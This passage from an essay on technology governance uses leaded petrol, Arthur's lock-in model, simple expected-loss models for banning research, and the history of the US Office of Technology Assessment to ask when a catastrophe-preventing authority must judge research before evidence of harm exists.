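The catalytic converter helped to overcome the resistance. Car makers adopted it because of the Clean Air Act of 1970, and leaded petrol ruins it, so General Motors, which had sold its interest in Ethyl in 1962, now needed unleaded petrol for its new cars. The EPA issued its health regulation in December 1973, the courts upheld it in 1976, and the United States finished phasing out leaded petrol in 1995, seventy years after the conference. The average lead level in American children's blood fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000. Much of the world took longer. Health Policy Watch's *Global campaign that ended leaded petrol can provide lessons for phasing out* reports that 117 countries were still using leaded petrol in 2002,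 though none does now.

These accounts come largely from the winning side. Bridbord and Hanson wrote the regulation, and the industry had attacked Needleman over his research on lead and children's intelligence. But the fall in blood lead and the survival of the refineries do not depend on their opinions. Germany also cut the lead in petrol sharply in 1972 and again in 1976, apparently at little cost to its economy, which suggests that the technical changes were not very expensive. Britain, which had Europe's largest factory for lead additives, moved more slowly, so the main obstacle seems to have been political.

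### Arthur's model of lock-in

A technology can become entrenched even if no company defends it. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how in a model best known in its 1989 version. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), begins with an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side is well ahead by chance, everyone else joins it. Offering individual drivers a small reward to switch sides would then be useless.

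In the full model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and each must choose technology A or technology B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because experience leads to better versions. Someone who prefers B therefore compares two values:

value of A = a + s × (number of people who have adopted A)

value of B = b + s × (number of people who have adopted B)

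Here a and b are what technologies A and B are worth to this person before anyone has adopted them, and s is the value that each adopter adds. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online exposition of the 1989 version, shows that this person switches to A when A's lead over B exceeds (b − a) / s. If people in this group prefer B by 10 units and each adopter adds 0.5, they switch once A leads by more than 10 / 0.5 = 20 adopters.

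Once A is 21 adopters ahead, everyone chooses it, even people who prefer B, and its lead grows with each new adopter. If the group that prefers A has equally strong tastes, B wins in the same way when it is 21 ahead. Until either technology has that lead, each new adopter is equally likely to choose A or B. With these numbers, lock-in takes 441 adopters on average. Nobody can predict the winner at the start, but if A gets 10 ahead, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 74 per cent.

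The model also shows why control becomes more expensive. Suppose an authority learns that B is safer and pays people to choose it. When A leads by 10, the people who prefer B need no payment, and the others need just over 15 units each. When A leads by 100, the payments must exceed 40 units for those who prefer B and 60 for the others. When A leads by 1,000, they must exceed 490 and 510, so a subsidy that would have been ample early on no longer changes anyone's decision.

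Arthur assumes that people cannot delay choosing a technology, that nobody owns the technologies or manipulates their prices, and that adoption keeps making them better. If the improvements eventually level off, two competing technologies can share the market. Leaded petrol did not fit the assumption about ownership. Until it lost a Supreme Court case in 1940, Ethyl refused to let dealers wholesale its additive if they used alcohol in other fuels.

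Arthur acknowledges that the most common kind of lock-in fits none of his models. People adopt a technology because it suits their circumstances. By the time those circumstances change, users and other machinery have adapted to the technology. Discovering a hidden harm is one such change, so this kind of lock-in comes closest to what Collingridge described.

### What force can and cannot reverse

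On Arthur's island, a small reward for switching sides of the road would fail, but an order for everyone to switch on the same morning could succeed if the authorities could enforce it. A narrow enforcer with global power might be able to enforce such an order, but whether it would still have a control problem depends on how the control window closes. The window can close through economic dependence, the spread of know-how, or discovery itself.

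Force is most useful against economic dependence. The EPA had to survive lawsuits, lobbying and an oil crisis before it could restrict leaded petrol, and a powerful enough enforcer could have ignored all three. It would still have had to supply fuel to existing cars while refineries changed their methods, and it could not have recovered the lead already in the soil, where it will remain for centuries. If a country relied on a technology for its food or electricity, banning it overnight could cause a catastrophe, which the enforcer's mandate would require it to avoid. But an authority with enough time and money can usually build a replacement, and the experience with lead and CFCs suggests that industries overstate the cost.

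Know-how is the practical skill needed to make something work, and it can spread long after the underlying discovery. Midgley found tetraethyl lead in an old German patent, so German chemists didn't need to discover the compound. But according to a German memo found after the Second World War, the country's wartime production of the additive, described there as indispensable to modern warfare, was due entirely to plans and know-how that American companies had licensed to Germany shortly before the war. The US government could have tried to block the licence before it was granted, but once the Germans had learned the process, the Allies would have had to destroy the factories to stop production.

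Know-how can also be forgotten. By the 1960s people had largely forgotten the alternatives to lead in gasoline, and when Thomas Reed of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began studying alcohol fuel in 1974, he was unaware of the earlier work. An enforcer could encourage such forgetting by closing plants and restricting exports if only a few groups had the skill. But Reed could still take up the subject again, as could anyone else.

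A published discovery is even harder to control, because an enforcer can confiscate equipment but cannot make every reader forget a result. Often this does not matter, since causing widespread harm takes an industry too large to hide from a powerful authority. Anyone can still look up how to stop an engine knocking with lead, but leaded petrol caused widespread harm only because refineries and filling stations supplied it on a large scale. In the early 1970s, American cars emitted about 200,000 tons of lead a year.

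If a technology would let a small group kill millions of people with materials they can obtain unnoticed, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" example, control may be lost during the research, before there are any products or customers. The enforcer would have no large industry to inspect and would have to watch everyone who might use the discovery. An enforcer that relied on the usual signs of entrenchment, such as growing investment and sales, would get no warning.

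Control sometimes remains possible long after scientists have published the principle behind a technology. A weapon may still require rare materials or difficult skills, as nuclear weapons do, and these obstacles can give an enforcer decades to act. The time available depends on how much of the difficulty lies in using the discovery rather than making it.

### Acting at the research stage

Authorities can control research through its funding, which helps if the window for control can close during research. A funder can refuse one grant much more easily than governments can remove a fuel from 117 countries. Funders already attach conditions to grants, such as rules for experiments on people. Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that funders' decisions also influence privately funded researchers, who often follow the same standards.

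This advantage depends on who funds the research. Midgley did his for General Motors, so no public body could have stopped it by withholding a grant. A narrow enforcer might have legal power over company laboratories as well, but it would first have to find out what they were working on, without the grant applications in which scientists tell a public funder what they intend to do.

Cheap tools weaken the advantage further. Hobbyists with gene-editing kits do not need a grant or a university laboratory, and they do not belong to a small professional community whose members can restrain one another. Parson sees only two broad responses. Authorities can intervene earlier, while researchers are still developing the capability and before companies distribute it, or they can let events take their course and hope for the best. He thinks authorities should be more willing to intervene early, and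 accepts that they would sometimes control more than necessary.

Early intervention may prevent a dangerous tool from reaching the public, but it does little about tools that people already own. Someone could use them to make a dangerous discovery at home and apply it at once, leaving enforcers no time to act between the research and the harm.

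## Whether a mandate to prevent catastrophe forces early judgment

A narrow enforcer that waits for evidence may act too late, so it seems obliged to rule on research before anyone knows whether it is dangerous. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The enforcer must prevent every catastrophe, including the first.
2. With some technologies, the control window closes before evidence of catastrophic harm arrives.
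3. The enforcer must therefore judge those technologies without evidence.

### Testing the argument

Most regulators learn from disasters. An enforcer charged with preventing catastrophe cannot wait to learn from one, but it can learn from smaller accidents and attacks. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization is so high that several cities could blow up in his "easy nukes" world without reaching it. He expects such destruction to create strong public support for drastic measures. The duty to prevent the first catastrophe therefore requires early judgment only when the first serious accident or attack could itself be the catastrophe, as with an experiment that destroys the planet or an engineered virus that kills billions after a single release.

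A duty to prevent catastrophe also cannot require reducing the risk to zero. Almost any research has some tiny chance of ending in catastrophe, so the enforcer would have to forbid nearly all of it. A workable mandate would have the enforcer weigh the remaining risk against what would be lost by removing it.

The premise about lost control is true of fewer technologies than it first appears. Bostrom warns that the time between everyone recognizing a danger and needing protection from it could be short, or "even negative", partly because diplomacy is slow. Throughout the Cold War both superpowers accepted that nuclear weapons might annihilate them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. An enforcer that already had global power would not need to negotiate a treaty, so it would have more time than today's governments. It might also have some time to act after a discovery.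 Bostrom describes a biological technology that at first requires special equipment and expertise, so that for several years only people working in certain laboratories could misuse it. Screening those people would reduce the risk while the authorities prepared more lasting protection.

The time available also depends on how people obtain the evidence. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, in which people discover a technology's effects by building or using more of it, from learning by waiting, in which their understanding improves while the technology stays at the same scale. Physicists did not need to set off a nuclear explosion to calculate whether one would ignite the atmosphere.

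The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb discovered an error in their calculations only when the United States tested the bomb in 1954. They had predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, because they assumed that only one of two lithium isotopes would contribute to the reaction. The other isotope contributed even more, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom considers it lucky that the scientists made their mistake in this calculation and not in the one about whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

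The enforcer of a mandate to prevent catastrophe has to judge research early if people can learn of the danger only by doing the research, and doing it once is enough to cause the catastrophe or give others the means to cause it. The enforcer will then have no direct evidence of harm, but it may still know that a chemical persists in the environment, or that a method would make enriched uranium cheaper. The mandate does not settle whether the enforcer should ban the research or let it continue, and letting it continue is also a judgment that the risk is acceptable.

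### The cost of banning and the cost of waiting

A small model makes the choice clearer. Suppose that an enforcer must either ban a research direction now or wait and try to stop it later if it proves dangerous. Four quantities matter:

- p is the chance that the direction is catastrophic.
- L is the loss if the catastrophe happens.
- B is the benefit that people forgo if the enforcer bans a harmless direction.
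- q is the chance that the enforcer recognises a dangerous direction later and stops it in time.

A ban is a mistake only if the direction is harmless, which has a probability of 1 − p. Waiting is a mistake only if the direction is dangerous and the enforcer fails to stop it. On average, the two policies cost:

cost of banning now = (1 − p) × B

cost of waiting = p × (1 − q) × L

Suppose that p is 0.001, B is 1 and L is 10,000, so that a catastrophe is 10,000 times as bad as losing one harmless direction. The expected loss is then 0.999 from banning and 10 × (1 − q) from waiting. Banning is better unless q exceeds about 0.90, which means that the enforcer misses fewer than about one dangerous direction in ten. If L is 1,000,000, the expected loss from waiting is 1,000 × (1 − q), and banning is better unless q exceeds about 0.999, a miss rate below about one in a thousand.

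The same formulas give the smallest chance of catastrophe that justifies a ban, which is B / (B + (1 − q) × L). The table shows this threshold, slightly rounded, when B is 1.

| Chance of stopping a dangerous direction later (q) | Threshold if L = 10,000 | Threshold if L = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
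| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.999 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 1,000 |

The pressure to ban early comes largely from the enforcer's limited ability to stop dangerous directions later. If L is 10,000 and the enforcer can stop only half of all dangerous directions later, it should ban any direction with a chance of catastrophe above 1 in 5,000. If it could stop 99 per cent of them, that threshold would rise to 1 in 100.

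Late control requires both knowledge and force, because q is the chance of recognising the danger in time multiplied by the chance of then being able to stop it. If each of these is 95 per cent, q is about 0.90. An enforcer that nobody can resist but that recognises only 70 per cent of dangers in time has a q of 0.7, and more robots or soldiers would not raise it.

The results are very sensitive to p, which nobody knows accurately. With L at 10,000, if the true value of p is 0.01 instead of 0.001, the enforcer should ban the direction unless q exceeds about 0.99. If p is 0.0001, a ban is worthwhile only if the enforcer has practically no chance of stopping the danger later. A tenfold error either way can reverse the decision, and the historical counts of false alarms are far too imprecise to rule out an error that large.

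The model also makes both policies look better than they are. In the model, a ban always works and late intervention does no harm. In practice, researchers might continue in secret after a ban, and a country may already depend on the technology by the time it intervenes.

### Five hundred research directions

An enforcer would have to judge many research directions at once. Suppose there are 500, each with an independent 0.001 chance of being catastrophic. The probability that none is catastrophic is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent, which leaves about a 39 per cent chance that at least one is. An official who hears that figure will be tempted to ban the whole class.

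The figure does not justify such a ban by itself. On average, a ban on all 500 directions would block harmless and dangerous ones in a ratio of almost a thousand to one. If q is 0.95 and L is 10,000, the expected loss per direction is 0.5 from waiting and 0.999 from banning, so waiting also has the lower expected loss across all 500. Waiting would leave about a 2.5 per cent chance that a dangerous direction gets past the enforcer. An enforcer that finds this intolerable must believe that L is greater than 10,000, and should repeat the calculation with a larger number.

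Research directions are rarely independent, however. Bostrom adds elastic bands between some of the balls in his urn, so that pulling one out drags others along. Suppose the 500 directions belong to 50 groups of ten, and each group is either entirely catastrophic or entirely harmless. The chance that the 500 include any catastrophic direction falls to about 5 per cent, but if there is one, there are at least ten. Banning a whole class then makes more sense, if its members share a mechanism of harm and not just a name.

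Even a moderately reliable warning sign lets the enforcer avoid most of the bans. Suppose that 90 per cent of catastrophic directions show the sign, and that 10 per cent of harmless ones do too. About 50 of the 500 independent directions will show it, and each of these has about a 0.9 per cent chance of being catastrophic. With q at 0.95 and L at 10,000, the threshold for a ban is about 0.2 per cent, so the enforcer should ban these 50 and permit the other 450. The chance that at least one permitted direction is catastrophic is about 5 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the original 500.

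### Surveillance as a substitute for bans

An enforcer that wants to forbid less research can try to get better at stopping dangerous research late. With 500 directions and L at 10,000, raising q from 0.5 to 0.99 reduces the total loss due to waiting from 2,500 to 50. Banning everything would mean a loss of about 500. Better late control is therefore preferable to a blanket ban if the resources it requires are worth less than about 450 times the benefit of one harmless direction.

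The harms would include a loss of privacy and a danger of tyranny, since the improvement would come mainly from watching people more closely. Bostrom points out that a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, so it would have to be in place before the dangerous discovery. He suggests that governments could build one and leave most of its powers unused until they needed them. He admits that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", which they might reduce by designing the system to work only when several independent parties consent. An enforcer could thus avoid judging research early by committing to surveillance before it had evidence that it would need the system.

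Surveillance would also lead to mistaken judgments about people. Bostrom mentions an extreme policy of imprisoning anyone whom unreliable indicators gave more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He thinks the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter after an attack had ruined a few cities. An enforcer that relied on late intervention might arrest more scientists, even if it closed fewer laboratories.

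Even perfect surveillance would not help much against a risk that nobody understands, so q would be close to zero. With L at 10,000, the enforcer should then ban any direction with a chance of catastrophe above about 1 in 10,000, if it can estimate that chance. Surveillance would also help less once researchers had published a dangerous discovery.

### Option value

In the model, the enforcer chooses once between a permanent ban and permission. If it can learn more before making a final decision, keeping both choices open has a value that economists call quasi-option value, or more loosely option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the idea in 1974, as did Claude Henry separately. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, summarise the conditions under which it favours delaying an all-or-nothing investment: the future benefits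 are uncertain, the investment is irreversible, and the investor can learn about the benefits in the meantime. They argue that the effect also holds widely when people can choose how much to invest, which other economists had disputed.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that its owner can preserve or clear for farming. Preserving it permanently is worth 320 if it turns out to contain valuable genetic information and 60 if it does not. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140. If the two possibilities are equally likely, committing to permanent preservation is worth 190 on average. Waiting is worth 230, because the owner can preserve the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it does not. Clearing the forest immediately is therefore justified only if it is worth more than 230, rather than the 190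 that a simple comparison with permanent preservation would require.

Permitting dangerous research is like clearing the forest, because nobody can undo a discovery. An enforcer who forbids the research for now, like someone who keeps the trees, can still permit it later. On this comparison, option value favours an early ban, sometimes even when average losses alone would not.

But a ban can also be hard to reverse. Researchers move to other fields, laboratories close, and officials get used to enforcing the ban. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, identifies two kinds of irreversibility that "work in opposite directions". Permanent damage to the environment is a reason to act early, while compliance spending that can never be recovered is a reason to wait.

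In Pindyck's basic model, a government can pay an unrecoverable cost to end emissions of a pollutant, and the harm done by each unit of pollution changes unpredictably over time. The government should act only when this harm reaches the ordinary break-even level multiplied by γ / (γ − 1), where γ is always greater than 1 and falls as the future becomes more uncertain. A fall in γ from 2 to 1.5 raises the threshold from twice the break-even level to three times that level, so more uncertainty justifies a longer wait. The pollutant in this model does its damage gradually, so the result does not apply directly to a sudden catastrophe.

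Economists have not found a general rule for whether the irreversibility of environmental damage or of policy costs matters more. Pindyck reports work by Charles Kolstad on a pollutant that stays in the environment permanently. If the policy has no unrecoverable costs, faster learning is a reason to pollute less at the start. If some costs are unrecoverable, uncertainty may justify either more or less pollution. Sims notes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that the economic irreversibility is often larger.

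In the enforcer's model, the difficulty of lifting a ban can change the decision. With p at 0.001, L at 10,000 and q at 0.95, the expected loss is 0.5 from permitting the research and waiting, and 0.999 from a permanent ban, so permission is better. Suppose the enforcer can instead ban the research for a few years while scientists find out for certain whether it is dangerous, and the delay loses a tenth of the benefit. If the enforcer always lifts the ban on harmless research, the expected loss is only about 0.1, and the temporary ban is better than permission. If half of the bans on harmless research become permanent through inertia, the expected loss rises to about 0.55, and permission is better again. In this case, a temporary ban is worth imposing only if the enforcer will usually lift it when the research proves harmless.

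### Learning while research is stopped

The enforcer also has to learn something during a temporary ban. The OECD chapter observes that delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve people's ignorance. Bostrom imagines a favourable case in which the Manhattan Project's scientists calculate a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and know that ten more years of study would settle the question. Their leaders would presumably have wanted to wait, but would have feared that Germany might build the bomb first. A global enforcer could have removed this reason to hurry by stopping both sides.

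Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, considers the opposite case, in which people learn about a technology's harm only by using it. In his model, two technologies compete over two periods, and either may turn out to be harmful. Each becomes less likely to be harmful as more of the economy uses it without harm appearing. If a technology starts with a 20 per cent chance of being harmful, and half the economy uses it without harm, the chance falls to about 11 per cent. If nobody uses it, the chance stays at 20 per cent, so a complete ban imposed because of uncertainty about harm would leave that uncertainty in place.

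Gans finds that prohibiting research on one technology can cause large losses, and that making developers pay for harm afterwards often works better. But he assumes the harm is at most twice the size of one step of technical improvement. Liability would be much less useful for a catastrophe, because the developer could not pay for the damage and courts might no longer exist to order payment.

Some economists recommend expanding a risky technology gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that this is the best policy when society can learn about the risks over time. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a limit on how fast developers may scale up a technology, which the regulator raises as it learns that doing so is safe. They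 prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know how developers learn or exactly what they want.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, harm increases smoothly with scale, so a small expansion does only a little more harm. Limiting the speed of expansion would suit a technology that becomes dangerous as more people use it, but it would not help with a discovery that anyone could turn into a weapon as soon as they read about it.

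### Bostrom on which research to give up

Bostrom rejects stopping all new technology until people understand it better, though option value might seem to justify this if discoveries are irreversible. He defines technology broadly enough to include scientific ideas and ways of organising institutions, so a general halt would mean ending almost all inventive activity. He thinks this is unrealistic. He also thinks that a successful halt would lead to "permanent stagnation", which he counts as an existential catastrophe because it would permanently destroy humanity's potential.

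Bostrom makes exceptions for some lines of research, such as laser isotope separation, whose benefit would be slightly cheaper nuclear energy. In the model, p is relatively high and B is small. He would also give up work on biological weapons and on any form of climate engineering that would let one person drastically alter the Earth's climate. He advises researchers to think twice before speeding up work on DNA synthesis machines, which could make biological weapons easier to produce.

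These are comparatively easy judgments, because people already know how the technologies could do harm.

Bostrom's examples follow a principle he calls differential technological development, which is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. This can help even if people will eventually invent everything possible, because the order of inventions still matters. Suppose a weapon creates a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe every month until somebody develops a defence. If the defence arrives two years after the weapon, the total risk is about 21 per cent. If the enforcer delays the weapon by a year without delaying the defence, the risk falls to about 11 per cent.

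The knowledge problem makes the principle hard to apply, and Bostrom cites Collingridge on this point. Officials would also have to slow a dangerous technology without slowing the protective ones that depend on the same research. Delay provides no lasting safety if attack is still easier than defence once the technologies for both are fully developed.

A narrow enforcer could apply only part of the principle. It could slow dangerous research, but it might have no authority to pay for better vaccines or disease monitoring. It would have to rely on governments and companies to develop the defences while its bans held back the threats.

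### When a ban makes catastrophe more likely

Some bans would prevent people from developing defences. Research on how a flu virus becomes more transmissible could help an attacker, but it could also help scientists prepare countermeasures. People also need technology to protect themselves from natural disasters, for example to deflect a meteor. Bostrom acknowledges that delay is especially harmful if the world is losing a great deal in the meantime through deaths from ageing, avoidable suffering and the continuing risk of natural disaster.

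A ban may also send researchers and customers to an alternative whose dangers are just as uncertain. CFCs themselves replaced refrigerants known to be dangerous. If the enforcer compares a suspect technology with a perfectly safe world, rather than with what people will use instead, it will ban too much.

The model can include lost protection. Let s be the chance that a harmless direction would prevent some other catastrophe of the same size. The cost of a ban becomes:

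cost of banning now = (1 − p) × (B + s × L)

With p at 0.001, q at 0.90 and L at 10,000, banning and waiting have about the same expected loss if s is zero. If s is only 1 in 10,000, the expected loss from banning is about twice that from waiting.

Accounting for lost protection also changes the result when the possible loss, L, is enormous. In the original model, if L has no upper limit, the enforcer must ban every research direction that has any chance of causing catastrophe, unless it is certain to stop that direction later. If it treats extinction as an infinite loss, it cannot distinguish a one in ten chance from a one in a trillion chance, because the expected loss is infinite in both cases. Setting a maximum value for L avoids this, but that maximum then largely determines which research the enforcer bans. When L is large, raising it a hundredfold lowers the threshold for a ban about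 a hundredfold.

If a ban can block protection, a larger L raises the expected loss from both policies. When L is very large but finite, B hardly matters, and the enforcer should ban a direction only if p × (1 − q) is greater than (1 − p) × s. The first product is the chance that the research causes a catastrophe nobody stops, and the second is the chance that it prevents one. With p at 0.001 and q at 0.90, permission is better if s is slightly above 1 in 10,000, however large L becomes. Nobody can estimate such small chances accurately, but a huge possible loss is no longer enough on its own to justify a ban.

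An authority with a mandate only to prevent catastrophe gives no weight to the medicines or cheaper energy that a ban would prevent, so for it B is zero. Unless the research might also protect against catastrophe, the authority loses nothing by banning it. It will therefore ban any research with even the slightest chance of causing a catastrophe that it might fail to stop later. Giving an enforcer only one goal thus does not limit how much it interferes. Its mandate must either require it to count the benefits that others lose or forbid it to ban research below some level of risk.

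The combined effect of the enforcer's bans also matters. Losing one research direction out of 500 may do little harm, but losing all of them could do far more than 500 times as much, because each field depends on discoveries in others. If the bans brought the world close to permanent stagnation, the enforcer would be causing the kind of catastrophe it was supposed to prevent, and its mandate would require it to lift some of them.

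## The Office of Technology Assessment as an attempt at early warning

An enforcer can judge research early only if somebody has studied where it might lead. In 1972 the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to do such studies. Its founding law required it to give Congress "early indications" of the probable good and bad effects of technologies. Because OTA had no power to restrict anything, its history is mainly evidence about the knowledge problem: how much a competent public body can foresee, and whether the politicians in charge of it will let it look for dangers that nobody has asked about.

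### An airliner, a missile shield and a warning system

By the early 1960s members of Congress were voting on large technical programmes that few of them understood. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, quotes George Miller, chairman of the House science committee, who complained in 1963 that Congress had to take a great deal on faith. Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska added that committees often got their advice from the scientists who had thought up a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it.

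The problem became more urgent because of disputes over the government's funding for the development of a supersonic airliner and its plan for a system of missiles to shoot down incoming nuclear warheads. Many people suspected that politics had tainted the expert advice on both. Some of President Nixon's science advisers told Congress they opposed the projects, and in January 1973 he abolished their committee.

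Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House science subcommittee, supported science and expected technology to solve many problems, but he was increasingly worried about its side effects, especially on the environment. His subcommittee introduced the term "technology assessment" in 1966. He wanted an office that would give Congress independent advice and also monitor new technologies and warn of harm in time for Congress to act. His Republican ally Charles Mosher contrasted this early warning with the work of the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, which examined programmes "after the water is over the dam".

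The economist Larry Ruff told the subcommittee that the plan could not work because human societies were too complex for any committee to determine even the past effects of technology. He argued that Congress would do better to charge polluters a fee. The management writer Peter Drucker also thought long-term effects were unknowable and predicted a fiasco, according to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*.

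Industry leaders were more afraid that the plan would succeed. They spoke of "technology arrestment" and "technology harassment" because they believed assessment was regulation under another name. Their suspicion was reasonable because legislators would find it awkward to do nothing after their own experts had described a danger.

The sponsors promised in reply that the office would have no power. Daddario insisted that he did not intend to regulate "every gadget". In the House debate of February 1972, his successors said that the office would not make policy or even recommend any. When an Ohio Republican objected that the committee's report called the office's board a "policymaking body", the bill's manager immediately conceded that the phrase was a mistake.

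They also talked less about the environment and more about Congress's rivalry with the president. Jack Brooks of Texas noticed that the president would appoint four of the board's eleven members and have influence over others, so the House replaced them all with members of Congress. It then passed the bill 256 to 118. Kunkle doubts that the bill would have passed without this appeal to rivalry. The appeal made the office possible, but it also meant that most of those who voted for it wanted help in arguments with the White House and had not asked for a warning system.

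### How the office made a report

The final law gave control of OTA to a board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a congressional committee chair, the board, or OTA's director after consulting the board could start a study. Ordinary members of Congress could not request one. In practice, nearly all requests came from committee chairs. OTA also required the committee's senior minority-party member to agree to these requests, and the board had to approve each study before work began.

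An advisory council had ten outside members, such as scientists and engineers, plus the heads of two other congressional agencies. It could comment on OTA's plans and findings only when the board asked.

The law forbade OTA to run laboratories. Once the board had approved a study, a small staff team reviewed the existing research, recruited an advisory panel from opposing sides of the issue, held workshops and hired contractors. In this way an office of fewer than 200 people consulted about 2,000 outside experts a year. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, the staff then wrote a draft, reviewers inside and outside the office criticised it, and the director and the board approved the revised version for release.

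A full OTA report usually took 18 to 24 months and cost about half a million dollars. OTA could not recommend one policy over others. It had to describe several options and the likely consequences of each (Leary, 1995, *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*).

The procedure worked well when there was plenty of research to review. In 1983 a committee asked OTA about lie detectors, which psychologists had been testing for decades. OTA found no scientific basis for using them to screen personnel, and in 1988 Congress strictly limited their use by employers. But a team that studies a new line of research has far less to read, and most of the people who understand the subject are the ones doing the research.

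The Congressional Research Service counts about 750 OTA publications, including background papers and case studies as well as full assessments. OTA's annual budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. It reported 42 staff in its first year, between 123 and 143 from 1978 to 1991, and 210 in 1993, though by then it may have started counting contractors.

### From early warning to answering requests

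Daddario became OTA's first director, but the board soon limited what he could do. When the board held its first joint meeting with the advisory council, in January 1974, council members began to suggest subjects for study, including environmental policy. Mosher, by then the board's vice-chairman, warned them that Congress would rebel if OTA appeared to be making policy. OTA's staff instead surveyed congressional committees for subjects.

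The first study was about generic drugs. Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's chairman, wanted it because drug manufacturers and government experts had contradicted each other before his health subcommittee. The board had planned to hear the council's views before approving any study, but the council would not meet for another month. Senator Ernest Hollings called the delay ridiculous, and Daddario agreed to go ahead. The question was legitimate, but Congress did not need a warning about it because members were already arguing over it.

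Harold Brown, the president of the California Institute of Technology, resigned as the council's chairman in 1975, which Kunkle attributes to the board's neglect of the council. The New Atlantis quotes the outgoing chairman's complaint that OTA concentrated on immediate problems and neglected to examine the indirect effects of technology "before those effects are upon us".

Daddario left in 1977, during a dispute over whether Kennedy was using OTA for his own purposes. Several board members had placed their own aides on OTA's staff. The next director, Russell Peterson, a chemist and former governor of Delaware, ended this practice even though a senator threatened to halve his budget. He then tried to revive early warning. His staff asked more than 5,000 outsiders for advice and drew up a list of priorities that included water, food and disease prevention. Senator Orrin Hatch, a board member,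 was angry that the list also proposed a study of population growth and mentioned contraception. Peterson resigned in early 1979, after less than a year and a half.

Kunkle presents the list as a bid for independence that nearly destroyed the office. The Office of Technology Assessment's own account describes more agreement: every board member took part in setting the priorities, a joint meeting with the council supported the process unanimously, and the board approved seven of the subjects in 1978. An agency describing its own planning would naturally emphasise agreement. But the seven subjects included applied genetics and the effects of nuclear war, and The New Atlantis found people still citing OTA's work on nuclear weapons about 25 years later. The board was evidently willing to accept some foresight as long as it controlled the list.

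John Gibbons, a physicist who directed OTA from 1979 to 1993, returned the office to answering requests. He surveyed the committees every year to find out what they needed, and the office's reputation improved. But committees don't ask about dangers that nobody has noticed, and they usually ask about a technology once they have a bill to write or a dispute to settle. By then companies, agencies and voters often have something to lose, and the control window may be closing.

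### The missile-defence quarrel and the closure

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against nuclear missiles. In April 1984 OTA published a background paper on whether lasers and similar weapons in space could provide one. A physicist working under contract wrote it without the usual advisory panel. He concluded that such a shield was too unlikely to work for the public to count on it or the government to base policy on it.

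The Pentagon and the White House objected strongly to the paper, and the administration accused OTA of exposing defence secrets, a charge that Kunkle reports did not hold up. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's usual quality controls but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the programme. Gibbons had three experts review the paper, and they told him not to withdraw it. Heritage described all three as unsympathetic to missile defence. OTA followed more of its normal process for its later reports, which were still discouraging. The 1988 report concluded that the system could at best destroy "a modest fraction" of incoming Soviet missiles.

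Kunkle writes that OTA largely avoided contentious subjects after 1984, though the 1988 report was a conspicuous exception. Many Republicans did not forgive OTA for that report. When Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 and promised to cut spending, they chose OTA as a target, though it accounted for only about 1 per cent of Congress's own budget. They argued that other agencies did the same work and that OTA's reports came out after the decisions they were meant to inform. OTA's director admitted reports sometimes lagged behind legislation, but said his staff gave interim advice when asked.

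Staying out of quarrels had not won the office many supporters either. It had dealt mainly with committee chairs, so most new members barely knew it existed. "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one," Gibbons told Leary. OTA closed at the end of September 1995, leaving unfinished a study of how to protect against terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Six years later, after someone mailed anthrax to Congress, members searched for OTA's old reports on such weapons.

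### What two assessments foresaw

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981) was one of the studies from Peterson's list, although thirty representatives had asked for a similar study in 1976. Scientists had only recently learned to move genes between species, and companies were beginning to use altered bacteria to make medicines. The table compares some of OTA's forecasts with later events.

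| Subject | Forecast in 1981 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | The drug industry would benefit first, and probably most | US regulators approved human insulin from engineered bacteria in 1982 and an engineered hepatitis B vaccine in 1986 |
| Interferon, a protein that fights viruses | Sales of tens of billions of dollars a year if it worked against many viruses and cancers, far less if it did not | It became a treatment for hepatitis, some cancers and multiple sclerosis, but not a general remedy |
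| Industrial chemicals | Effects worth billions of dollars a year, across dozens of chemicals, within 20 years | Petroleum is still the industry's main raw material |
| Crops | Little effect until breeders could grow whole plants from altered cells, which they could rarely do with maize or wheat | US farmers began planting engineered maize and soya widely in 1996; engineered wheat is still rare |
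| Livestock | Limited use of sex selection within 10 to 20 years | Companies have sold sexed cattle semen since about 2000 |

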